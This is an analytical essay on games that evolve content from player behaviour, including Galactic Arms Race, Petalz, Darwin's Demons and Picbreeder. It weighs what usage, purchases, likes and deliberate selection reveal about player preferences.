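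They also suggested asking three groups of players to rate their guns. One group would get guns from the normal system, another random guns, and the third guns from novelty search, an algorithm that selects whatever differs most from what it has already produced. The third group is included because players may value evolved guns mainly for being new. If players rated the novelty search guns as highly as the normal system's, tracking what players fire would have added little.

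Nobody seems to have published any of these experiments on Galactic Arms Race. The closest successor, *Procedural generation of music guided weapons* (2014), also evolves weapons from use, but their patterns respond to background music. It is a proof of concept that leaves formal evaluation to future work.

A few studies of other games did ask players. In *Infinite Art Gallery*, where people walk through rooms of evolved paintings and sculptures, 30 users rated their enjoyment at an average of 4.2 out of 5. That score covers the whole game, so it doesn't isolate what the evolution added. Nesheim tested evolved challenges in an online game and found no increase in enjoyment, but the study had only 13 participants and the challenges were bred for difficulty. Andreasson, Granath and colleagues, in *Procedurally Generated Content in Games and its Effect on Player Experience*, compared generated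 levels with handmade ones and found gameplay problems in the generated levels that the handmade ones didn't have. None of these studies shows whether Galactic Arms Race would have been less fun with a hundred good handmade guns.

### The game after the experiment

Hastings and Stanley report that an earlier paper on the game won the best paper award at a 2009 conference on computational intelligence and games, and that the game was a finalist in a competition for independent developers.

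The commercial version did less well. By January 2013 it was on sale for $4.99, according to a review on the blog Dad's Gaming Addiction, and its developers were gathering votes to get it into the Steam store. The reviewer, who had received a free copy from Hastings, gave it 8 out of 10 and praised the weapon evolution. Mento was more doubtful, and found the gun-editing tools fascinating but hard to understand. Hastings and Stanley had left open whether editing would be rewarding or frustrating, and Mento's reaction is one player's answer.

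The game came out on Steam in June 2014, where 40 of its 86 user reviews (46.5%) were positive. Reviewers were judging the whole game, including its missions and graphics, and many may not have sought it out, since the developers had also sold it cheaply in bundles. The reviews are therefore weak evidence about evolution as a method, but they give no sign that it was enough to make a commercial game succeed.

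The number of simultaneous players on Steam peaked at 237 in March 2017, and a count in autumn 2025 found nobody playing. The store page still lists a multiplayer mode for up to 32 people, but with so few players, the shared breeding that Hastings and colleagues studied can hardly take place.

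## Petalz, where players breed flowers and trade them

Petalz is a Facebook game about growing flowers on a virtual balcony. It shares the CPPN genome, the NEAT algorithm and one of its creators, Stanley, with Galactic Arms Race, and in both games players produce new content for one another. The games differ in how parents are selected. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook co-written by Petalz's lead author, Sebastian Risi, notes that Petalz users "directly choose which flowers to reproduce", whereas Galactic Arms Race infers preferences from its usage statistics.

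Breeding in Petalz is therefore explicit selection. Selection by use happens afterward, as flowers spread between players. Players display some flowers, sell some and post some to friends' Facebook pages, and other people never see the rest. Petalz doesn't compute fitness or pick parents. Displaying and buying flowers only affects which ones other players see, and those players then decide what to breed.

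### How a network draws a flower

Most of the pictures a CPPN can draw look nothing like a flower. Risi, Lehman and colleagues (2015) dealt with this in *Petalz* by starting from a circle and having the network deform it. For each direction θ around the center, the game runs the network once to find how far the flower extends. It then runs the network again for every point between the center and that edge to get the point's color.

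This alone would produce a colored blob. To get petals, the game feeds the network sin(Pθ) instead of θ. As θ goes once around the circle, sin(Pθ) runs through the same cycle of values P times, so the network's output repeats P times too. The game sets P to 6. Suppose a very simple network returns a radius of

1 + 0.3 × sin(6θ).

The edge then swings between 1.3 and 0.7 six times around the flower, which makes six rounded petals. If the network first passes the sine through a bell curve, which gives the same output for a number and its negative, the pattern repeats twice as often and the flower has twelve petals.

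Risi and colleagues chose 6 as the multiplier in sin(6θ) because it looked best at the size of the game's flowers. An even number also saves time by letting the game draw a quarter of the flower and copy it to the rest. But players can never breed a flower with five petals, as many real flowers have, because no function of sin(6θ) can repeat exactly five times around a circle.

Flowers also have inner and outer parts, so the game draws each flower in layers. It runs the same network for each layer, with an extra input for the layer's depth, and draws the smaller inner layers on top. Since one network produces all the layers, their shapes and colors tend to match.

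### Breeding on the balcony

Pointing at a flower opens a menu. The player can pollinate the flower, which mutates its genome, or cross-pollinate it with another, which mixes the two genomes. Either action produces up to five seedlings, each a miniature of the adult flower. The player decides which seedlings to plant, and these take up to several minutes to grow.

A player therefore chooses first the parent and then the seedlings. This is much like using a picture breeder, except that each round offers five candidates rather than a dozen or more, and the wait for a flower to grow gives the player a reason to do something else. The textbook chapter notes that people often don't spend much time on breeding sites, even if they enjoy them for a while, and suggests that putting the breeding inside a game can help.

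The same menu lets the player clone a flower, store it, sell it, post it to a friend's page or look at its family tree. It also lists the four people who contributed most to the flower's ancestry. The player can visit their balconies and water or like the flowers there.

### The market

Players buy and sell flower seeds for coins, which they earn partly by growing new flowers. A seller can ask any price from 10 to 9,999 coins and pays 10% of that price to list the flower for up to six days. Buyers can sort the listings by price, date or number of likes, or view one seller's flowers. A permanent section offers starter flowers that the developers evolved in advance, so nobody has to buy from other players.

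Risi and colleagues intended the fee to discourage people from flooding the market with poor flowers, but it is low. Listing a flower for 100 coins costs 10, so a seller who only wants to make money should list it if the chance of a sale is better than one in ten. Asking the minimum price reduces the fee to one coin. The fee probably does more to discourage unrealistic prices than to keep out bad flowers.

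Some players buy a flower to decorate their balcony, while others buy one to breed from and may care more about the flowers it could produce than how it looks. Buying a flower for breeding is close to explicit selection, because the buyer knowingly picks another player's flower as a parent.

### Why a costly action can be a better signal

A player should buy a flower only if it is worth at least its price to them, so a sale at 164 coins shows that somebody valued the flower at 164 coins or more. A like is weaker evidence of a flower's value because it takes only a click.

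This reasoning depends on players treating game money as worth something, and some evidence suggests that they do. Castronova (2008), in *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, randomly assigned 43 players to two copies of a fantasy world that were identical except that a health potion cost twice as much in one. Over a month, players in the more expensive world bought 43% fewer potions. Safferling and Lowen (2011), in *Economics in the Kingdom of Loathing*, analyzed every market transaction over three years in a game with more than a million players and found that its markets were efficient.

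However, Petalz players earn coins by playing, so someone who plays every day can buy flowers on a whim, while a newcomer has to choose carefully. Counting purchases therefore gives more influence to players who spend more time in the game, even if a newcomer's one purchase reflects a stronger preference.

An action can also be informative because it is separate from using the item. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of a recommendation system that maximizes engagement. In the model, a person decides deliberately whether to engage, but impulse determines how long they stay engaged. Some items are more tempting and others more rewarding, and the system keeps offering the tempting ones unless the person refuses them.

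Suppose a tempting item gives the person 8 units of reward and a better one gives 10, and that people spend twice as long on the tempting one. Refusing it means giving up 8 units now to get 10 later. In the model's hardest case, where other users' behavior has made the tempting item the default, this pays off only for someone who looks ahead more than

10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5 interactions.

Now add a button for showing disinterest, which costs the person 1 unit of reward to press. The person no longer has to refuse the tempting item every time to get the message across, and the threshold falls to

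(10 − (8 × ½ − 1)) ÷ (10 − 8) = 3.5 interactions.

In Shirali's model, the button helps more when it takes less effort to press, and at 4 units of effort it makes no difference. The benefit therefore comes from letting people communicate a preference without changing what they consume, not from the effort itself. This is a theoretical result that assumes the system knows how each kind of user behaves, but it describes an advantage of Petalz's breeding menu. Players can keep a favorite flower on the balcony and breed from a different one, whereas Galactic Arms Race players can't separate the two choices because they vote for a gun by using it.

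### Four months with 22 players

Risi and four colleagues tested the game for four months with 22 players, including themselves. The highest individual figures all came from the other players.

| | Total | Highest for one player |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers bred | 3,703 | 1,206 |
| Market listings | 826 | 157 |
| Sales | 241 | 71 bought, 36 sold |
| Flowers with at least one like | 130 | |

Most strikingly, the flowers on players' balconies were on average 103 generations removed from those that seeded the game, and the longest line had 288. The average in Galactic Arms Race was 16, even though it had many more players. People can evidently keep choosing deliberately for a long time if they enjoy it and can stop whenever they like.

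Players also shared the work. The average balcony flower had about seven contributors, or roughly 14 generations per contributor. That is within Takagi's usual limit of 10 or 20 generations for a single user, so the game may not have made individuals much more patient with any one line of flowers, but it let other players continue a line when someone tired of it.

Players exchanged flowers mainly through the market. Flowers for sale also had about seven contributors, and 73% of balcony flowers descended from flowers that other users had bred. A single purchase anywhere in a flower's ancestry is enough for it to count, so the percentage can be high even if such purchases are rare. Over 103 generations, a 1.3% chance per generation of breeding from someone else's flower would produce the same figure.

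Balcony flowers were on average only 6.7 generations removed from the market, which is a better sign that trade mattered. Players were buying flowers, breeding from them for a few generations and displaying the results. If everyone had bought that often, almost every balcony flower would have had an ancestor from another player. The 27% that had none therefore probably belonged mostly to players who preferred to breed on their own.

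### How little the likes could tell

Only 130 of the 3,703 flowers (3.5%) received a like. Flowers averaged 0.04 likes each, or about 150 likes in total over four months. That was fewer than the number of sales, even though a like was free and a flower sold for 164 coins on average. Unlike a purchase, a like gave the player nothing in return. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people shape their recommendations, reports that only a small percentage of users give explicit feedback, and that they tend to be the more expressive ones.

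A signal can be accurate and still be too rare to rely on. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyze how a recommendation system should combine several kinds of behavior into one score. They call a behavior value-faithful if people do it more often with items they value on reflection than with items they don't. If producers aren't trying to manipulate the score, the best weight for each behavior is proportional to

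value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the system's estimate.

The estimates usually vary more when there is less data. If likes were three times as faithful as purchases but the estimate for likes had six times the variance, purchases should get twice the weight of likes. Milli and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings because it had so much more viewing data.

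Petalz never combined its signals into a score, but Risi and colleagues used likes to judge whether the market was working. Sold flowers averaged 0.64 likes, compared with 0.36 for all listings. If each sale used up one listing, unsold flowers averaged about 0.24. Risi and colleagues conclude that buyers placed more value on flowers that people found attractive.

That is plausible, but the likes may have caused some of the sales. Players who sorted the market by likes saw the most-liked flowers first and could buy one without looking much further. Price mattered as well, since the average asking price was about 239 coins for unsold flowers and 164 for sold ones. Risi and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

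The like counts are also inconsistent. An average of 0.36 likes over 826 listings is about 300 likes, roughly twice the total for all flowers in the game. Most likely, players listed some popular flowers several times, so the same likes counted more than once. The comparison may therefore depend on a few popular flowers.

Balcony flowers averaged 0.5 likes, more than ten times the average for all flowers. Risi and colleagues take this to mean that players tended to display their more attractive flowers. But much of the difference could be due to exposure, because players gave likes while visiting one another's balconies and could hardly like a flower that its owner had put in storage.

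### How much a small test can show

The test shows that the system worked, because people who could have bred alone or from the starter flowers often chose to build on flowers they had bought from others. The test is much weaker evidence about what ordinary players would do.

Five of the 22 players had built the game and presumably wanted it to succeed. One of the others bred about a third of all the flowers, and one made 29% of the purchases. If either had lost interest in the first week, the totals would be quite different. In a group this small, players may also have bought flowers to be friendly or to help with the test.

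Petalz also had no version without a market for comparison. Risi and colleagues write that the market helped players evolve more desirable flowers, but the players might have bred equally attractive ones alone. A simple check would have been to show people unlabeled flowers with and without market-bought ancestors and ask which they preferred.

By 2015 Petalz had more than 1,900 registered users, who had bred 38,646 unique flowers, an average of about 20 per user compared with 155 in the test. Many of the later users probably tried the game once or twice and left, as people often do with free Facebook games, while a few bred a great deal. Risi and colleagues don't report the later users' purchases, likes or generations, so the evidence on trade comes almost entirely from the original 22 players.

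Players could buy a 3D-printed copy of a flower, which was the most expensive thing they could do with one. The game turned the flower into a three-dimensional model, with petals that curved upward and tapered at the edges, and sent it to a commercial printing service. Paying real money for a flower should be good evidence that a player values it. Customers had ordered 24 printed flowers by 2015, but most of those customers were the researchers and their colleagues. Risi and colleagues suggest that people "appear willing" to pay for printed flowers, but so few orders are weak support for that claim.

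### Eighty species to collect

While developing Petalz, Risi and colleagues came to think that breeding pretty flowers wouldn't keep people playing without some measure of progress. Collecting games such as Pokémon measure progress against a fixed list of creatures to find. Petalz had no such list because its flowers didn't belong to predefined kinds. *Automatically Categorizing Procedurally Generated Content for Collecting Games* (Risi, Lehman and colleagues) describes how the researchers created a list.

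The researchers used a self-organizing map, an algorithm that sorts examples into groups without human labels. The map is a grid of 5 by 16 cells, and each cell holds a prototype, a rough picture of one kind of flower. They trained it on 2,000 varied player-bred flowers. They shrank each image to 50 by 50 pixels, converted it to black and white, and used only one quarter of it, or 625 pixels, because the flowers are symmetric.

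For each training flower, the algorithm finds the cell whose prototype is most similar. It then moves that prototype, and to a lesser extent its neighbors, toward the flower. If a pixel is 0.2 in the prototype and 1 in the flower, a step of half the difference raises the prototype's pixel to 0.6. A neighbor's pixel that also starts at 0.2 but moves by a tenth of the difference rises only to 0.28. The steps and the neighborhood shrink as training goes on. Training produces 80 prototypes, each defining a species, arranged so that similar shapes are next to each other.

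The researchers also tried sorting flowers by their genomes, but this put some very different-looking flowers in the same species, because a small genetic change can greatly alter a flower's appearance. Sorting by image worked better, but the images had no color, so a red flower and a blue flower of the same shape would usually count as the same species.

When a player breeds a flower of a new species, the game opens a chart of all 80 species and highlights the new one. The chart also shows the prototypes of the species the player hasn't found yet, so the player knows roughly what to aim for.

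### What the reward does to the signals

Before the chart existed, a player who planted a seedling, kept it and bred from it probably liked the flower or hoped to get something better from it. With the chart, the player may be breeding from an ugly flower because its petals are halfway to those of a missing species. A second flower of a species earns no credit, even if it is much prettier than the first. The game would still record which flowers the player pollinated and kept, but these records would be weaker evidence of what the player found beautiful.

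The effect could spread to the market. Risi and colleagues expect players to value flowers from rare species more because they are hard to find. A player might pay a high price for a flower mainly because few people have bred one like it, or buy a plain one as a starting point for filling a gap. Either purchase would still show that the buyer wanted the flower, but not that the buyer liked looking at it.

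The feature can still be worth having. Wanting to complete a collection is a real preference, and some players may enjoy it more than choosing colors. Rewarding variety could also improve the search, because players would explore shapes they would otherwise ignore. It is a problem only if someone uses the resulting data to find out which flowers people like.

Neither paper reports how players' behavior changed after the feature was added, and the 22-player test took place earlier. Research on other activities suggests that the effect could be large for some people. Quartz's *people have an irrational need to complete sets of things* describes an experiment by Barasz and colleagues with more than 7,000 potential donors to the Canadian Red Cross. Among those who chose to give gifts, 21% gave all six items when the website presented them as a "Global Survival Kit", compared with 5% when it presented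 them as separate gifts and 3% when it emphasized cash. The six items were the same in each case, so the number of blankets donated would have been a poor measure of how much people cared about blankets.

According to Quartz, the researchers also warned that a set of 200 parts might put people off, and Barasz advised making a set slightly larger than the number people usually complete. The average registered Petalz user bred 20 flowers, enough to fill at most a quarter of the chart. The chart may have mattered mainly to the most active players, who also produce most of the data.

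*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* describes a closer parallel, because users were rewarded for an action that normally expresses a judgment. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the quality of questions and answers. The site gives a badge to users who vote on 600 questions, if at least a quarter of their votes are on questions. The researchers examined the daily votes of 6,916 users in the five weeks before and the five weeks after they earned the badge.

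About 20% of them voted much more as they approached the badge, and most of these almost stopped after earning it. The badge evidently prompted many of their extra votes. But more than 40% voted at the same rate throughout and seem to have earned the badge simply by using the site.

Earlier studies had overestimated the effect, partly because of how they lined up the data. Everyone who earns the badge votes on the day they earn it, because a vote takes them over the threshold. If researchers average many users' activity around that day, they will see a peak even if nobody cared about the badge. Hoernle and colleagues call this phantom steering. A plot of breeding in Petalz around the day each player found a new species would show a similar peak, because players find new species by breeding.

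The study counted votes and didn't check whether the badge-seekers' votes were less careful. It also covered only people who earned the badge, so the share of all users who chased it was probably smaller. Still, it suggests that a reward changes the meaning of only some people's actions, and that it's impossible to tell from a single recorded action whether the person was one of them. A better test in Petalz would have been to give the chart to a random half of the players and compare what the two halves bred and bought.

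### Keeping players coming back

The researchers were open about wanting people to play for longer. The first paper on the game, *Combining Search-Based Procedural Content Generation and Social Gaming* (Risi, Lehman and colleagues, 2012), begins by saying that a steady supply of new content engages players for a longer time and reduces the burden on developers. The 2015 paper explains that free games make their money from advertising and in-game purchases, so their developers have a reason never to let the game end. It says that such games keep players coming back by "exploiting our curious and competitive nature", and presents evolved content as a way to meet the resulting demand for novelty without paying artists to produce it. (Petalz itself still took a team of six, including one artist, more than three years.)

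But players chose which flowers to breed, and the game did not select flowers for engagement. A flower that kept people on the site for hours would have left no descendants if nobody had chosen to pollinate, cross or clone it. Risi and colleagues tried to increase playing time through the rules around breeding. The collection chart, a feature meant to keep people playing, also affected breeding by giving players new reasons to choose one parent over another.

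## Games in which the signal measures strength

Flowers in Petalz can't beat one another, so players can choose which ones to breed by their looks. Most games give players something to win, which gives them a reason to use whatever works, whether or not they enjoy it. A 2012 role-playing experiment that bred characters' abilities from use ran into this problem in its first tests. In games with evolving enemies, such as Darwin's Demons, players select enemies mostly by failing to kill them, which doesn't express a preference.

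### Abilities with a built-in cost

Role-playing games usually sort characters into classes, such as fighters and healers, each with its own set of abilities. *In Search of Patterns* (Pantaleev, 2012) used an evolutionary algorithm to look for useful combinations of abilities outside the familiar classes. In a small text-based game built for the study, two people each command a party of four characters, each with four abilities. A character can use only one ability every ten ticks of game time, so using one means passing up the other three.

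Every ability has two effects, a benefit and a cost to the side that uses it. Each effect has four attributes, and the resulting eight attributes are the ability's genome. An ability that strengthens a friend's attacks at the expense of magic might look like this:

| Attribute | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Damage | Magic regeneration |
| Value | +6 | −3 |
| Duration | 20 ticks | 20 ticks |
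| Target | Friend | Friend |

The game adds the value to the target's score and removes it when the time is up. This scheme can represent many standard features of the genre. A health potion, for example, is a large increase in health regeneration that lasts one tick.

Mutation could easily produce an ability with an enormous benefit and a trivial drawback. To prevent this, the game's balancing function assigns a worth to the benefit and the drawback, compares them, and adjusts their values if necessary. It runs just before players see a new ability and rewrites the genome itself, so the ability's offspring inherit the adjusted values.

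After each battle, the game picks parents by roulette-wheel selection, as Galactic Arms Race does, but an ability's chance of being picked depends on how often players have used it. An offspring inherits each attribute from one parent or the other, with an occasional mutation. Players can replace abilities they already have with any of the new ones, and the game discards the new abilities that nobody takes.

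There are at most 32 potential parents, because each of the two parties has four characters and each character has four abilities. At the start there are only 24, since each character begins with one handmade ability that can't breed. An archive also saves abilities with high fitness and sometimes brings one back, even in a later game.

### Players used what won

The game counts how often players use an ability instead of measuring how effective it is, because Pantaleev assumed that players would naturally use the most effective ability in any situation. Pantaleev also hoped to learn which combinations players prefer. If the assumption is right, the count can't show this, because a player who loves a weak ability but uses a strong one to win will add to the strong one's fitness.

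In the first tests, players collected abilities that attacked the enemy's health regeneration and had costs unrelated to health. The game adds a character's regeneration to its health every tick, so pushing regeneration below zero drains health. A rate of −4 for ten ticks, for instance, would take 40 points. Armor and dodging protect characters from ordinary attacks, but the rules Pantaleev lists include no such protection against a drain, and an ability's cost hardly matters if the enemy collapses first. The strategy beat many of the alternatives, though not all, and Pantaleev had to change the balancing function.

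When winning matters, use can reveal taste only among options that are about equally strong. Players' tastes presumably didn't change when Pantaleev adjusted the function, but the abilities worth using did. The use counts from those tests could therefore be mistaken for evidence that players loved draining health. Galactic Arms Race partly addressed this problem by holding the strength of its guns constant. Pantaleev's game depended on valuing every effect correctly, and players had a strong incentive to find any mistake.

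After the adjustment, four people played six games, averaging about 14 battles each. Some players won by surviving the opening while building up small, long-lasting effects. Suppose one ability adds 1 point of damage for 200 ticks and another adds 5 points for 10 ticks. If a character uses one of them every 10 ticks, the long-lasting ability gives the bigger bonus from the sixth use on, because its effects add up. Players often had to sacrifice two or more characters to get that far.

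The sacrifice was a smaller loss than it seems, because a character's effects remained after it was knocked out, and the character returned for the next battle. In the most extreme version, an ability gave a long-lasting benefit but reduced its user's health to zero.

That ability also shows that a count of uses can be a poor measure of strength. A character can use it only once per battle, however decisive it is, but might use a modest healing ability 20 times, which would give the healing ability 20 times the fitness. If the sacrificial ability spread at all, it was probably because players deliberately picked it from the list of new abilities.

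The tactics also made magic points more valuable. Pantaleev had included them mainly for players to spend on benefits. But when a character's magic ran out, all the effects it had applied disappeared, so players who relied on long-lasting effects couldn't let that happen. Abilities that attacked or defended magic regeneration became highly sought after. A value for magic that was right at the start would therefore have been too low a few battles later. A designer who wants use to reflect taste has to keep correcting such values as players learn.

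The experiment was small, with about 84 battles. Pantaleev describes the tactics but doesn't count how often players used them, and didn't test a version with random abilities for comparison. Players chose their abilities between battles, so they might have put together the same tactics from random abilities. The tests show that players found strategies the designer hadn't planned, but breeding abilities based on use may have contributed little to that.

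### Enemies that breed by surviving

Darwin's Demons is a space shooter modeled on Space Invaders. A student team at the University of Idaho made it under the biologist Barrie Robison and the computer scientist Terence Soule. Each alien has a digital genome that controls its appearance, traits and behavior, and each wave is a generation. According to Soule and Robison, aliens gain fitness by being aggressive, accurate and long-lived, so the ones that players find hardest to kill produce the next generation.

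Like Galactic Arms Race, the game breeds aliens based on what players do, but a player who misses an alien hasn't chosen it. An alien that is fun to fight and one that is infuriating get the same score if they survive equally long and shoot equally well.

*Evolving Agents Without Human Intervention*, by Funes, describes a similar earlier project in which computer players for the game Tron evolved by competing against humans. Funes then ran a similar setup without humans to show that programs bred that way would not have become so good at beating people. The humans contributed their skill as opponents, and their preferences among the programs made no difference.

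Game Developer's *The Blind Game Designer* is a first-hand account of designing Darwin's Nightmare, a mobile shooter whose enemies have 16 genes, each of which switches an ability on or off. At first every ability was an advantage, so evolution could only move toward an enemy with all 16. The designer then paired advantages with drawbacks, such as greater speed with slower firing, much as Pantaleev did.

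Enemies in Darwin's Nightmare gained fitness by shooting close to the player and by coming close themselves, but only those that reached the bottom of the screen could become parents. The game therefore bred enemies that flew off the screen as fast as possible and mostly didn't fight. The designer changed the rule so that enemies could become parents when they left the screen or died, but this favored dying early. The problem went away only when every enemy became a potential parent as soon as it appeared. The fitness formula had rewarded good shooting throughout, but the rule about which enemies could breed had a stronger effect.

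### Space cows

Players of Darwin's Demons found a way to control the breeding. Before the game's release, the team held a high-score contest at a university gaming event, and the winner would design a new ship. Most players lasted four or five minutes, but a few kept going for more than half an hour. Robison explains that they shot the most aggressive and accurate aliens first and left the harmless ones alive as long as possible. After several generations they had what Robison calls "space cows", aliens that hovered in a corner and never fired.

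This worked because aliens gained fitness by surviving, and the player decided which ones survived. Suppose every alien earns 1 point per second for staying alive, and a dangerous one earns another 3 points per second for its attacks. If both last 20 seconds, the dangerous alien scores 80 and the harmless one 20. But if the player shoots the dangerous alien after 4 seconds and spares the harmless one for 60, the scores are 16 and 60, so the harmless one is more likely to breed.

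These players knew that the game bred its enemies and chose the parents on purpose, which made the selection explicit. Robison says they weren't more skilled than the others, but in Ronson's interview *How Evolution Can Make Video Game Minions Into Big Bads* calls the players who used this strategy "super, ultra gamers", so skill may have helped.

These players directed the search very effectively toward a high score, but not toward enemies they would enjoy fighting. Soule told Ronson that the trouble with the strategy was that "now the game is boring". The team weakened the strategy before release by changing the fitness functions. They didn't want to remove it, because players who discover it learn something about evolution. They hoped it might get a player from the 12th generation to the 20th, but not let the player survive forever.

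### Harder is not the same as better

The team wanted to know whether evolution was making the game harder and whether it was making it more compelling. According to Robison's summary of the tests they presented at a conference, the game became progressively more difficult with evolution. The aliens also evolved differently when the team changed the fitness function and when players chose different ships, weapons and defenses.

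This is good evidence that the aliens adapted to the player. It doesn't show that people enjoyed the game more, because enemies can become harder to beat without becoming more fun to fight. Space Invaders also gets harder, without any evolution. When Ronson asked how they knew that evolution would improve games, Soule answered that opponents would respond more intelligently to the player's decisions. That is a reasonable hope, but only players can say whether such opponents are more fun. The game sold over 600 copies in its first three months, which Robison considered not bad for a new independent studio, but sales that small are little evidence of whether evolution made the game better.

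In the studio's next game, Project Hastur, players defend a base with towers. *Playable Experiences at AIIDE 2018* (Samuel, Reed and colleagues, 2018) includes the developers' description. Enemies gain fitness by damaging towers or by approaching and damaging the base. The game chooses parents by tournament, comparing a few enemies and breeding the fittest. The developers expected that a player who built many flamethrowers would very likely face enemies that resisted fire.

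Later experiments suggest that players have less control over the outcome than this example implies. *Is Evolution Predictable?* compares three styles of play under four sets of evolutionary conditions, with several repeats of each. The researchers sorted the enemies in the first and last generations into types and measured how much the types differed. The enemies became very diverse, but their traits were unpredictable whatever the style of play, even across repeats of the same conditions.

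The enemies may still have adapted to each style. The developers had noted that random mutations could produce different enemies that were equally effective against the same strategy. But this means that a player's tactics put pressure on the enemies without determining what they become. The players who bred space cows had much more control, because they picked the parents one by one.

A designer can also choose the difficulty in advance and use evolution to match it. *Illuminating the Space of Enemies Through MAP-Elites* (2022) describes an algorithm that does this for each combination of weapon and movement, such as a swordsman that follows the player. It keeps the enemy whose calculated difficulty is closest to the designer's target, so an enemy that is too strong scores as badly as one that is too weak by the same amount. In 100 runs with a very easy target of 11, the average error was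 less than half a point for every combination listed. The researchers measured liking separately, by asking volunteers to judge the enemies' quality in an optional questionnaire.

Players may not notice such adjustments. In *From Frustration to Fun* (2025), 18 people tried three versions of a puzzle game that used a genetic algorithm to adapt its difficulty. Most (89%) found the game stimulating, but the players rated the three versions similarly and didn't feel that the adaptive difficulty had made a difference. With so few players, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

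## Picbreeder, where people choose on purpose

On Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007 and ran until about 2016, users clicked on the pictures they wanted to breed from, whereas the players who bred space cows picked the parents by shooting everything else. Picbreeder came from the same university as Galactic Arms Race and also used NEAT to evolve CPPNs, so the two are useful for comparing explicit selection with selection by use.

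*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site worked. A user saw 15 pictures, picked between one and 14 of them as parents, and pressed a button to produce the next 15. If the line had gone wrong, the user could press a Back button to return to an earlier generation. Users published the pictures they were happy with. Anyone could then branch a published picture, which meant starting a new session from a copy of its network. The original stayed on the site, so two people could take the same picture in different directions.

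An earlier site, the Living Image Project, had visitors vote on one shared population and needed 300 votes for each generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had reached generation 25. On Picbreeder, one person could produce a generation with a couple of clicks. The average published picture evolved for about 20 generations in its own session and 151 in total, because users built on one another's work.

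Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, use surviving data on 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

### What ratings and branching showed

Picbreeder's front page listed the top-rated pictures and, separately, the most branched ones. Ratings are explicit judgments of finished pictures, whereas branching is a kind of use, because people branch a picture to make something from it. The site counted branches without asking anyone's opinion.

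Users' ratings partly matched their choices of which pictures to branch. An average of 1.09 users branched each top-rated picture (one with at least three ratings and an average of 3 or more), compared with 0.27 users for pictures in general. The front page probably caused some of this difference by making top-rated pictures easier to find.

Top-rated pictures also had more successful offspring, with an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for all pictures. Secretan and colleagues conclude that the site was right to promote promising designs. But the two differences are almost the same size:

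1.09 ÷ 0.27 = 4.0, and 0.37 ÷ 0.09 = 4.1.

Assuming that each picture's number of children was proportional to the number of users who branched it, a child of a top-rated picture was no more likely than any other child to become top-rated. Top-rated pictures may have had more top-rated children only because they had more children.

There were 763 top-rated pictures. At 0.37 top-rated children each, they were the parents of about 282 others on the list, or 37%. The remaining 63% came from pictures that weren't top-rated or from a random start. If the site had bred only from its top-rated pictures, it would have lost many of its best lines. (Some of the parents may have missed the list only because few people rated them, as the average picture had just 1.37 ratings.)

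A picture's average rating and the number of users who branched it had little to do with how long its line had been evolving. The correlation between average rating and total generations was 0.088, and in a one-month sample the correlation between generations and the number of users who branched a picture was −0.02. More generations produced larger networks, but people liked many of the simpler pictures just as much.

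### Following a changing interest

One of Picbreeder's best-known pictures is a car. Earle and colleagues trace its published ancestry from a face through an eye and a frog. Somebody who wanted a car would hardly have started with a face, but a user breeding faces can notice something else in one of the 15 pictures and breed for that instead.

A Picbreeder user can change the direction of evolution with a single choice, because every picture on the next screen descends from the ones the user picked. Changes take longer in Galactic Arms Race, which keeps breeding from an old favorite weapon until the player has fired a new one enough to overtake it.

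*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested what happens when the goal can't change. Woolley and Stanley took six pictures from Picbreeder and made each one the target of an automated search, using the same algorithm and kind of network as Picbreeder. Fitness measured how closely a candidate resembled the target. Each search had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation.

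| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | |

Users found the skull after about 1,100 pictures, at 15 per generation, while each failed run tried 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a donut and a dish, which a search that rewards resemblance to a skull would tend to discard.

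The comparison is somewhat unfair to the automated search, because the researchers chose the targets after people had found them. Picbreeder's users produced thousands of pictures, and the skull was one of the most striking. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that breeding the same skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible for a person, and that users who arrived wanting a particular picture were often frustrated. Deliberate choice worked well for people willing to accept whatever interesting picture turned up, but it gave them little control over what that picture would be.

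Breeding from randomly picked parents tests more directly whether the choices mattered. Nobody did this for Galactic Arms Race, but Secretan and colleagues did it for Picbreeder, using a similar spread of generations. The random pictures had some structure, but none of those they show looks like anything familiar. The researchers judged this themselves, though the contrast with a recognizable skull or butterfly is easy to see.

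### Attention spent and information gained

A choice on Picbreeder takes attention, but it also conveys more than most behavioral signals. One way to compare them is in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one picture out of 15 gives at most

log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits.

A rating from 1 to 5 gives at most 2.3 bits of information, and a choice to take or refuse a gun gives about 0.93 bits if players take 35% of the guns they see. Bits measure only how much a choice narrows the possibilities, so a careless click counts as much as a careful one.

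By August 2010, Picbreeder's users had made over 155,000 selections. At 15 pictures per selection, they had looked through roughly 2.3 million pictures, about six times the number of guns that the Galactic Arms Race server generated. Picbreeder's selections took three years, while the server generated its guns in two months, so Galactic Arms Race went through about three times as many candidates per month.

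The number of judgments per person was also similar in Picbreeder and Galactic Arms Race. Excluding the most prolific user, people who published on Picbreeder averaged about 17 pictures each, or about 355 selections at 20 generations per picture. The average Galactic Arms Race account had 376 chances to take or refuse a gun. The game also recorded millions of shots, but its fitness rule used most of them as little more than a sign of each player's current favorite gun.

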